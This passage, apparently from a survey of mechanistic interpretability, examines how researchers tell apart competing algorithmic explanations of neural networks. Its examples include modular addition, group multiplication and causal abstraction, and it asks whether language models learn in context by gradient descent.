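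### Clock and pizza

Researchers have gone further with modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. On a clock, p = 12, so 5 + 9 gives 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that transformers can solve this task equally accurately by two different procedures.

In both, the network places the numbers around a circle, so that number a has the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 360°/p. The clock procedure adds the two angles. To do so it multiplies coordinates, using the identity

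cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

The pizza procedure averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint's direction is half the sum of the angles, possibly turned by 180°, so doubling it gives the right answer. Three pairs that add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock illustrate this.

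| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the center | Doubled direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1 | 60°, or 2 o'clock |
| 5 and 9 | 210° | 0.5 | 420°, the same as 60° |
| 4 and 10 | None | 0 | None |

A network can double the angle without multiplying. If u is the midpoint's direction, |cos u| − |sin u| has the same sign as cos(2u) and is close to it in size, and a feed-forward layer can easily compute absolute values. But the procedure fails when the two points are opposite, as 4 and 10 are, because their midpoint is at the center. When p is odd, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of w, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

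A probe that finds the numbers arranged in a circle doesn't distinguish the clock procedure from the pizza procedure. Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b. Under the clock procedure, the score doesn't depend on this difference, but under the pizza procedure, it shrinks as the two points approach opposite sides of the circle. They also measured how the output responds to small changes in the two numbers' vectors. The pizza procedure starts by adding these vectors, so the same change to either has the same effect. When a network multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other.

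The standard transformer behaved like the clock on both measurements. A transformer with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally behaved like the pizza, as one might expect, since uniform attention can only average. The dependence on a − b appears in the output scores, so detecting it doesn't strictly require looking inside the network. The two networks agree on which answer is best but compute different functions. Regression researchers have a harder problem, because GD and Newton's method compute the same function from the matching start.

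### Two ways to track a state

Researchers have also used internal evidence to distinguish two procedures for tracking a changing arrangement. In a 2025 paper on how language models track state, Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformers to read a list of permutations, such as swaps of objects, and report the final order. A network could apply the permutations one at a time, but its number of layers would then limit the length of the list it could handle.

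Some of their networks instead combined neighboring permutations into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. With eight permutations, this takes three rounds instead of eight steps. It works because the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same. Other networks first worked out the parity of the result, which is whether an even or an odd number of swaps would produce it. Parity is easy to compute by counting the odd permutations in the list. Knowing the parity cuts the 120 possible orders of five objects to 60. These networks then used pairwise combination to find the right order among those 60.

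Li and colleagues first predicted what results probing and replacing activations should give for each procedure. For example, parity should be readable in early layers only if the network computes it separately. They found that networks consistently learned one of the two procedures, and that networks relying on pairwise combination alone tended to generalize better. Researchers studying regression could likewise predict the results for each layer under gradient descent, Newton's method and closed-form updates before testing a network.

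### The dispute over group multiplication

Multiplying permutations is a harder case. A network is given two permutations, a and b, and must output the single permutation ab that has the same effect as doing b and then a. Five objects have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 pairs. In 2023, two groups of researchers studied small networks trained on this task and gave different descriptions of how the networks computed the answer.

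Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every permutation, in such a way that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab. According to this account, the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹.

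For the correct answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. Entries of such matrices explained much of the networks' weights and activations, which supported the account.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues argued that the networks use cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a certain feature, such as moving the object in place 1 to place 3. If b does this and a moves the object in place 3 to place 5, then ab moves the object in place 1 to place 5, which narrows the answer from 120 permutations to 24. Several such facts together leave only one answer.

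The two accounts are hard to separate because the quantities they describe overlap. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5-by-5 matrix, with a 1 in row k and column j if the permutation moves the object in place j to place k, and zeros elsewhere. These matrices form a representation, and each entry shows whether the permutation belongs to a particular coset. If a network's neurons respond to cosets of this kind, representation matrices will also explain its activations. Akyürek and colleagues' probes had the same problem, because Xᵀy should be readable if the network runs any of several solvers.

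In 2024 Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross tried to settle the question with proofs, in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make it possible to prove with less computation that the accuracy is high, for example by showing that the network must behave the same way on many pairs. The proof has to assume the worst about any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

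Neither of the 2023 accounts alone yielded a useful guarantee with less computation than checking every pair. The networks have further structure that connects the two accounts. They use sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, and the permutations that move one vector in a set to another form a coset. For permutations of five objects, the five coordinate directions are a simple example of such a set. A proof based on this fuller description took about a third of the computation of a complete check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for somewhat less than half of the networks.

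The earlier accounts could still be correct even though they didn't give a useful guarantee, because a correct explanation can leave out too much for a proof. The remaining networks may work differently, or they may follow the same description with small irregularities that the proof had to treat as harmful.

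## Whether internal evidence picks out one algorithm

In the disputes over modular addition and group multiplication, researchers compared explanations already proposed, but others that nobody had thought of might have passed the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could search for every explanation of certain kinds. Almost all of these networks had more than one such explanation, and some had hundreds of thousands.

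### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux and colleagues describe two strategies for explaining a network. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behavior on its own, then work out what its parts compute. The other is to propose an algorithm, search the activations for its variables, and test the match with interchange interventions.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" uses exclusive or (XOR) as its main example. XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, then tried deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections. Of the resulting circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign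 logic gates to a circuit's neurons that fit the activations.

The second strategy was tested on two formulas for XOR. There were 159 ways to match a formula's variables to groups of neurons so that every swap gave the output the formula predicts, and both formulas had such matches in the same network.

An activation often has several possible readings, which helps explain the large numbers. Suppose two neurons both hold a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2. Either neuron could stand for "a or b", if 1 and 2 both count as true, or for "a and b", if only 2 does. XOR needs one of each, and researchers can't tell which neuron is which from ordinary inputs, but they can by intervening. Suppose they set the first neuron to 2 and the second to 0. The output should then be 1 if the first neuron stands for "or" and 0 if it stands for "and". The second strategy uses interventions like this, which is probably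 one reason it leaves fewer explanations.

The totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because the same formula in two places counts as two explanations, and adding a superfluous neuron to a circuit can produce another circuit. Two different formulas also passed every swap test, which is more troubling for identifying the algorithm a network runs.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones.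 Its last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behavior.

### Causal abstraction

The second strategy is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when an algorithm is a correct simplified description of a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for explaining neural networks. A mapping links groups of activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers can change some activations, run the rest of the network and translate the result into the algorithm's variables. They can also translate the change itself, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network under this mapping if the two results always match.

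*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The input is two pairs, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Suppose each input is 0 or 1, and two neurons hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal only if x₁ and x₂, the first pair, match, so together the neurons can stand for the variable "the first pair matches". On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. If researchers copy in the two neurons' values from a run in which the first pair was (0, 1), the algorithm predicts yes, because neither pair now counts as matching. The network also has to change its answer to yes, and has to agree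 with the algorithm on every such swap.

Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations to new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and convert back. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that, for the task with two pairs, rotating a trained network's activations was enough to reveal the two variables.

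### When the alignment map does the computing

A flexible alignment map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it if researchers may use any invertible map. The possible inputs must be countable, as they are for numbers stored on a computer. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's variables.

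Since different inputs produce different activations, a map can recover the input from the activations and use that input to compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map can return an activation that makes the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm predicts.

A network that runs GD could pass a test for Newton's method this way. Take prompts A and B from the swap experiments in the previous section, with β = 0.5. Suppose the network has taken two GD steps on A and has two left, which corresponds to one Newton iteration done and one left. A researcher then replaces Newton's approximate inverse for A with the one for B, which is 0.5I, so the last iteration should give the weights (1.75, 1). The network stores no approximate inverse, but the map can compute one from the examples. When converting back after the swap, the map can reset the network's current estimate to (0,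 0), from which the two remaining GD steps lead to (1.75, 1). The network then gives the same output that Newton's method would give after the swap, although only the map used an inverse.

The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that researchers would find them by training. Sutter and colleagues tested whether they would, using the Pythia language models. In the test sentences, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached a perfect score even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the score rose roughly as the model learned the task.

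Two results weaken the evidence from these experiments. Nonlinear maps trained on one set of names did badly on new names, so they did not capture a general variable for name order. On the task with two pairs, one proposed algorithm copied the first input, and no map scored much above 50% for it. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small in that case.

The choice of map can also change where a variable seems to be. With linear maps, the variables for the two pairs were much harder to find in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

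### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps one allows. They illustrate the problem with a second circuit for the task with two pairs. This circuit computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and also checks whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result of that check. An invertible translation turns this circuit into the algorithm that compares the pairs. The translation works out whether the second pair matches by taking the final answer if the first pair matches and the opposite answer if it doesn't.

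In their view, the second circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but the algorithm explains it poorly. A good explanation should also predict how a system handles new inputs and further training. For example, a child who really compares the two pairs should still succeed when arrows replace the faces on the cards. The second circuit judges the second pair without a separate step that it could reuse for arrows.

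Most researchers allow only linear maps. This rules out the map in the GD example if the activations hold only the raw inputs and labels, because computing S requires multiplying inputs together. But a linear map can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. This is a risk in regression, where Akyürek and colleagues read Xᵀy and the OLS weights more accurately with nonlinear probes.

Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular. Its activations also record whether the subject is a man or a woman, but the model ignores this when choosing the verb. A linear map can combine the direction that records gender with the direction that controls the verb. Swapping activations along the combined direction then makes "the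 woman" lead to "are", as if the model followed a rule that women take plural verbs. The researchers trained such a map on a real model, Pythia-1b, and it had this effect.

The researchers also found a less obvious case involving addition. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. The researchers looked for a "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't find one using rotations alone, but they did using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. When they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them to add. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the carry variable to add, but not proof, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

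Plotting the activations helps tell the cases apart. When a model uses a variable, its activations already lie in the region that produces the matching output. In the carry example, the activations for sums with and without a carry were separate, but both were in a region where the answer did not change. Only the intervention moved them into regions where the answer rose or fell by 10.

The same could happen in regression, because moving the final activations along the direction that the readout uses always changes the prediction. A linear map could connect this direction to a quantity that can be decoded from the activations but that the network doesn't use. A high score on swaps is therefore weak evidence unless the map also works on new kinds of prompts, fails on a network with random weights, and finds activations that the network needs.

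### What finite experiments can certify

Researchers can also make a narrower claim, one that an experiment can settle. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when this is possible. They consider claims of the form "this property of the mechanism is greater than c". Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ any mechanism that would make the claim false. A researcher can run several kinds of experiment, each with its own intervention and recording, and spends a share wₐ of the trials on experiment a. The information distance is

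D* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here Pₐ(θ) gives the probabilities of the possible results of experiment a under θ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one trial gives for θ over θ′ when θ is true. D* is thus the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher mixes the experiments in the best way. (Strictly, the minimum also covers rivals that come arbitrarily close to making the claim false.)

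If the distance D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. Otherwise, certifying it with an error rate of at most α takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. For an error rate of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so a distance of 0.1 requires at least about 30 trials on average.

He and colleagues built two small systems to show how much the choice of recording matters. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units that feed into each other, and the other is a chain in which signals only move forward. If a researcher sets the input and reads the output two updates later, any given output has exactly the same probability in both systems. D* is therefore zero, and no number of such trials can show that the network is recurrent. Recording one unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about 4. These figures apply when both systems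 are fully known in advance, and ruling out every other possible system would be harder. The outputs match only at this delay, so reading them at other times might distinguish the systems without any internal recording.

The distance between gradient descent and Newton's method with the matching start is also zero if researchers compare only outputs. To tell the two apart, researchers must record or change internal states, and they must specify what each hypothesis predicts they will see.

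He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to read a sequence of bits and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. For each network, they found the smallest set of hidden units whose values, when copied from another run, switched the output to that run's answer more than 90% of the time. That set contained two of the six hidden units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

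However, circuits of different sizes can run the same algorithm. In all 30 networks, the chosen units carry the same variable, whether the count so far is odd, and a network can store that variable in two units or in three. The circuit's size also depends on the 90% threshold. In one network, the circuit shrank from four units to three during training, though accuracy on the task was 100% before and after the change.

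In seven language models, He and colleagues tested 223 claims that some set of at most k attention heads is enough to carry the answer. They certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. That number depended mainly on how far the best set's success rate was above the threshold, and halving this gap roughly quadrupled the interventions needed. The usual practice is to estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set passes. With 100 prompts, this method accepted false claims 38% of the time when the best set's success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold.

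One working set of heads is enough to certify such a claim. Other sets of the same size may work just as well, so all 220 results are compatible with Méloux and colleagues' finding of many circuits in single networks.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) certifies how well a proposed explanation predicts the results of interventions, but it takes both the explanation and its mapping as given. A good score could therefore be misleading if the mapping, rather than the network, does the computing.

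### When two algorithms count as the same

To show that a network runs Newton's method, a researcher must first decide which other procedures would make the claim false. That depends on how much detail the description of the algorithm includes. Geiger and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent is a name for a family of procedures. The Adam optimizer is more specific, and Adam with a particular learning rate is more specific still. Two programs can therefore run the same algorithm at one level of detail and different algorithms at a finer level.

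*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a general criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. An interpretation here is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because this criterion compares whole sets of networks, researchers don't have to pick one explanation for each network.

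Researchers can test whether two networks run equivalent algorithms without knowing either algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behavior of interest, then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If the algorithms are equivalent, each network should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants. The score is 1 if similarity doesn't distinguish the two groups and 0 if each network is always closer to its own variants.

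Sun and Toneva checked the test on transformers they had built by hand. Each transformer decided whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list first and two looked for duplicates by counting, with 100 variants of each design. Pairs of different sorting designs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting design scored 0.01. So the test detected the difference between sorting and counting as well as smaller differences between designs.

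The test is harder to interpret with trained networks. To make the variants, researchers must know which parts don't matter, and as the XOR network shows, more than one circuit may reproduce the behavior. Differences in architecture or training data could also make two networks' activations differ. On the task of naming the recipient, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 on average against Pythia models, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Earlier researchers found different circuits in the two families, which supports the result, but the families also differ in other ways.

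For the regression solvers, we can work out directly what it takes to translate one into another. Preconditioned GD with a fixed matrix is the easiest case. If the matrix is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, write it as BBᵀ and replace the weights w by Bv. The update

w′ = w − βBBᵀ(Sw − Xᵀy)

then becomes

v′ = v − β(BᵀSBv − BᵀXᵀy),

which is plain GD on the inputs Bᵀx. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every step by 4 has the same effect as doubling the first coordinate of every input and running plain GD. So it is reasonable to call these the same algorithm with different preparation of the inputs, even though they give different predictions if nobody changes the inputs.

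The translation between GD on weights and GD on residuals depends on the examples. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied changes of notation when each variable has its own block of numbers. They proved that reversible changes within a block and rearrangements of the coordinates preserve every causal abstraction built on those blocks. Any change that mixes blocks breaks at least one of these abstractions. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are bits and someone replaces x₁ with x₁ XOR x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying x₂ into the new variable instead of setting it to a fixed value.

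Switching from weights to residuals mixes blocks in the same way, because the residuals depend on both the weights and the examples. For example, setting the weights to (1, 3) sets the residuals to (0, 0) on prompt B but to (1, −1) on prompt A.

A swap can therefore distinguish the two versions. After two GD steps on A, both predict 2.75 for the query (1, 1). If researchers copy in the state from B after the first step, GD on weights continues from (1, 3) and predicts 3.5. GD on residuals receives (0, 0), so it makes no further correction and stays at its earlier prediction of 4. The difference that Anderson considered almost meaningless thus matters for predicting the effects of interventions.

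| Procedures | What it takes to translate one into the other |
|---|---|
| Plain GD and GD with a fixed symmetric preconditioning matrix | A fixed linear change of inputs and weights |
| GD on weights and GD on residuals | A change that depends on the examples in the prompt |
| GD and Newton's method with the matching start | Computing an approximate inverse from the examples and skipping the steps in between |

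Under Sun and Toneva's criterion, whether a row describes one algorithm or different ones depends on which translations one allows. If the translations must be fixed linear maps, the first row describes one algorithm and the other two rows each describe different ones. If any translation is allowed, even GD and Newton's method with the matching start are equivalent. A fixed change of inputs cannot absorb a preconditioning matrix that varies from prompt to prompt, so a method with such a matrix is closer to Newton's method than to plain GD.

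By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has one underlying explanation, which consists of the computations it performs on its learned representations. This is plausible for the complete record of weights and activations, which is unique. But an explanation that people can understand must omit most of that record, and the XOR results show that different simplifications can pass the same tests.

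### What researchers can reasonably claim

One response is to accept any explanation that predicts a network's behavior and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. This seems right for explanations that agree on everything anyone wants to do with the network. GD and Newton's method don't, even with the matching start. If a network has reached the result of four GD steps and someone applies its update once more, it will reach the result of five GD steps if it runs GD, and of eight if it runs Newton's method.

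Requiring simple algorithms and simple maps rules out the most contrived explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that only one explanation remains, and networks may not store their variables simply. Some restriction is still necessary because the theorem shows that nearly every alignment succeeds without one. The most defensible choice is probably to fix the class of maps before looking at the results and use the same class for every rival algorithm.

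Certification then shows whether the data support the claim, but researchers still have to choose a claim worth certifying. In regression, a good candidate would be that swapping a certain state in layer 6 changes the prediction to within 5% of what Newton's method predicts, for at least 90% of random pairs of prompts. Researchers would fit the linear map on other prompts and test GD in the same way. The claim would not cover the other layers or every possible solver. But a network that runs plain GD should fail the test, and researchers could estimate in advance how many swaps they would need.

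## Whether the regression findings carry over to language models

The networks in the regression experiments learned only from regression prompts, whereas language models learn to predict the next word of ordinary text. Language models also get better at a task when the prompt contains examples, but might do so in a different way. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun et al., 2022) makes the strongest claim that they use gradient descent (GD). It argues that putting examples in the prompt has much the same effect on a language model as fine-tuning it on them. Fine-tuning is further training, in which gradient descent changes the model's weights.

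### Attention as a weight update

Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀. Training it on inputs xᵢ by gradient descent adds ΔW = Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the error signal for example i, already multiplied by the step size. The output becomes

(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The sum has the form of linear attention, with the errors as values and the training inputs as keys. Dai and colleagues use this algebra in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the examples from those of the query. For a query vector q, the head then computes

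W_Z q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W_Z + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q.

Here W_Z q is the head's output without examples, and the sums run over the examples' tokens. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the matrix W_Z. For instance, a token with key (1, 2) and value (3, 0) adds a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (0, 0). For q = (1, 1), the attention formula and the matrix both give (9, 0).

The identity holds for any keys and values, including those of a head with random weights. In gradient descent, eᵢ measures how wrong the layer is on example i, and it shrinks to zero once the layer fits that example. The value vᵢ, by contrast, is a linear function of a token's activation and need not measure an error. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values do carry labels or residuals, but only because the weights have a special form.

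### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues looked for evidence in two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On six text classification datasets, they put up to 32 examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, and compared both with the model's behavior without examples. To keep the fine-tuning as close to prompting as they could, they changed only the key and value matrices and used each example once, in the same order as in the prompt.

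| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also makes | 86% | 89% | None |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of the attention weights on the query's tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of the attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | About 0 for random weights |

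A correction is a query that the model gets wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. Prompting can get a high share of these corrections right simply because it is so accurate. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with prompting. Prompting must therefore have fixed at least 75% of the queries that the model got wrong without examples. Even if the queries it fixed were unrelated to those that fine-tuning fixed, we would expect it to get at least 75% of the corrections right. The measured share was 92%.

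The similarities are above chance but low. A cosine similarity of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of about 79°, so the two kinds of change point in mostly different directions.

Dai and colleagues also modified attention by analogy with momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent. Average accuracy on six tasks with examples in the prompt rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. The gain is weak evidence that ordinary attention works like gradient descent, since the modification also gives recent tokens more weight, which could help for other reasons.

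### Untrained models as a baseline

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and on copies of it with random weights. An untrained model can't learn a task from its prompt, so a learned optimizer can't explain its scores. The table averages the scores over five datasets. For the attention weights, it uses a corrected measure that compares changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves.

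| Model | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random, except for word embeddings and layer normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Entirely random | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Training made no difference to the first measure. On the second, the trained model scored higher on average, but slightly lower than the untrained model on two of the five datasets. Much of the similarity must therefore come from what trained and untrained models share, such as the architecture and the text they process. Comparing a score with that of random vectors shows only that the score isn't due to chance. To attribute it to something the model learned, researchers also have to compare it with the score of an untrained model.

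These results don't prove that the trained model avoids gradient descent, because two models can get the same score for different reasons. The measures also assume that each layer's change under prompting matches the same layer's change under fine-tuning. Deutch and colleagues accept that the correspondence could be looser.

They also found a flaw in the original measure of attention output, which scaled every output vector to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose that the output without examples is z, with length 1, and that prompting and fine-tuning add unrelated changes r and r′. If these are at right angles to z and to each other, and each has a squared length of 3, then z + r and z + r′ both have length 2. After scaling, the measured changes are

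(z + r)/2 − z = (r − z)/2 and (z + r′)/2 − z = (r′ − z)/2.

Both now contain −z, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25, higher than either average in the original paper. When Deutch and colleagues removed the scaling, the trained model's average over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Another problem is the order in which information reaches the layers. The examples in a prompt can affect layer 5 only through layers 1 to 4. Fine-tuning changes the weights of layer 5 according to the error at the model's final output, which depends on all the layers above. A forward pass can't reproduce the effect of this change in layer 5 unless the lower layers somehow predict what the higher ones will compute.

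The researchers therefore tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction through the model's final readout and learns only from the error of that prediction. The similarity of changes in attention output rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and that of changes in attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. Both scores are still low, and the variant's larger updates may have caused part of the increase.

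The regression constructions don't have this problem. Their gradient descent fits a small linear model to the prompt, and each layer can compute that model's errors from its activations. Deutch and colleagues stress that this is quite different from gradient descent on the language model's own weights, which Dai and colleagues proposed. Evidence that regression networks fit a small linear model therefore doesn't support Dai and colleagues' proposal, and language models could still fit one even if there is evidence against that proposal.

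### Prompting and real gradient updates

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that a transformer's ability to simulate gradient descent with suitable weights doesn't show that pretrained models do so. They also argue that the weights constructed for this simulation look unrealistic. In the language model LLaMA-7B, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

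This objection is weaker than it looks, because storing the inputs along other directions and rotating the key and query vectors together would leave few zeros in the weights without changing the algorithm. Shen and colleagues also ask how a model would adjust the step size to the number of examples. Softmax attention may do this automatically, because it averages over the prompt.

Their argument from order is stronger. Equivalent procedures must respond to reordering in the same way. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples, so their order doesn't matter, but the order of examples in a prompt does affect a language model's answers.

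Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent can also process the examples one at a time, as it did in Dai and colleagues' experiments. In the earlier prompt, input (1, 0) is labeled 2 and input (1, 1) is labeled 3. With a step size of 0.5 and weights starting at zero, using the examples in this order gives the weights (1, 0) and then (2, 1). The opposite order gives (1.5, 1.5) and then (1.75, 1.5). A single step on both examples together gives (2.5, 1.5) in either order.

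Shen and colleagues tested variants of gradient descent that depend on the order of the examples. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in ten orders, and its output probabilities varied more under prompting than after any kind of fine-tuning they tested. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes through the examples, and sensitivity to order fell as training continued, so a single pass might have come closer to prompting.

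They also compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning, on four datasets with up to eight examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. The gap was similar when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, a guess at where an internal model might be. Fine-tuning was also far less accurate than prompting. With eight examples it reached 36% to 49% accuracy, depending on the dataset, and it needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%.

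This is good evidence that prompting differs from long fine-tuning on a few examples. It is weaker evidence against gradient descent in general, because most pairs of fine-tuned models with different step sizes or training times also had little overlap. Two runs of the same algorithm can therefore look like different algorithms on this measure.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), in *IA2*, found a similar gap inside newer models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. Prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples produced different activations, especially in the middle layers. They then trained models to produce the same activations as prompting did, but without examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned them afterward. With four examples from a sentiment dataset, Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% accuracy this way, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuning alone and 85.4% for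 prompting. So a change of weights can capture much of what examples in a prompt do, but ordinary fine-tuning on those examples doesn't usually produce that change.

### The missing objective

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reviews the papers by von Oswald and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues. According to the post, the result holds for one linear layer but is doubtful for softmax attention, where the match was worse. The post also argues that regression leaves out much of what examples do in ordinary prompts. For example, the question "What is the capital of Germany?" could be followed by an answer or by another quiz question. A few answered questions about other countries show the model that it should answer, but they don't teach it the capital of Germany.

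The post criticizes Dai and colleagues more harshly. They built several of the similarities they list into the comparison, such as using the same examples in the same order. The post also suggests that any two changes that improve accuracy may resemble each other more than they resemble noise. Researchers could check this by fine-tuning on different examples of the same task. If the similarity to prompting stayed just as high, it would have little to do with learning from the particular examples in the prompt.

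The most important question is which function the "meta-gradient" is a gradient of. In regression, that function is the squared error on the examples, but Dai and colleagues don't name one for language models.

The comments on *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* partly answer it. One commenter defends GD++ as nearly the same as ordinary gradient descent on linear regression, and GD++ does transform the inputs in much the same way as a gradient descent step shrinks the error in the weights.

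Another comment proposes that a language model predicts each next token internally, compares the prediction with the actual token, and uses the error to improve later predictions. The post's author finds this idea as appealing, and as unproven, as the idea that the model runs gradient descent.

A third commenter points to the tuned lens, a method that trains a new readout for each layer of a language model, as Fu and colleagues did for regression. The readouts become more accurate with depth, which might mean the model keeps improving a single prediction. The author replies that almost any deep network would show this. An image classifier, for instance, detects lines first and faces later, and faces are more useful for naming the object. A single readout that worked at every layer would be better evidence. But a readout loses a little accuracy when researchers move it to another layer, and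 usually loses more the further they move it.

### Context as a low-rank weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, wrote the effect of a prompt as a weight change without dropping the softmax. Let a be the attention output at the query without the examples and a′ the output with them, and let W be the first matrix of the feed-forward network that follows. The smallest change to W that makes up for removing the examples is

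ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

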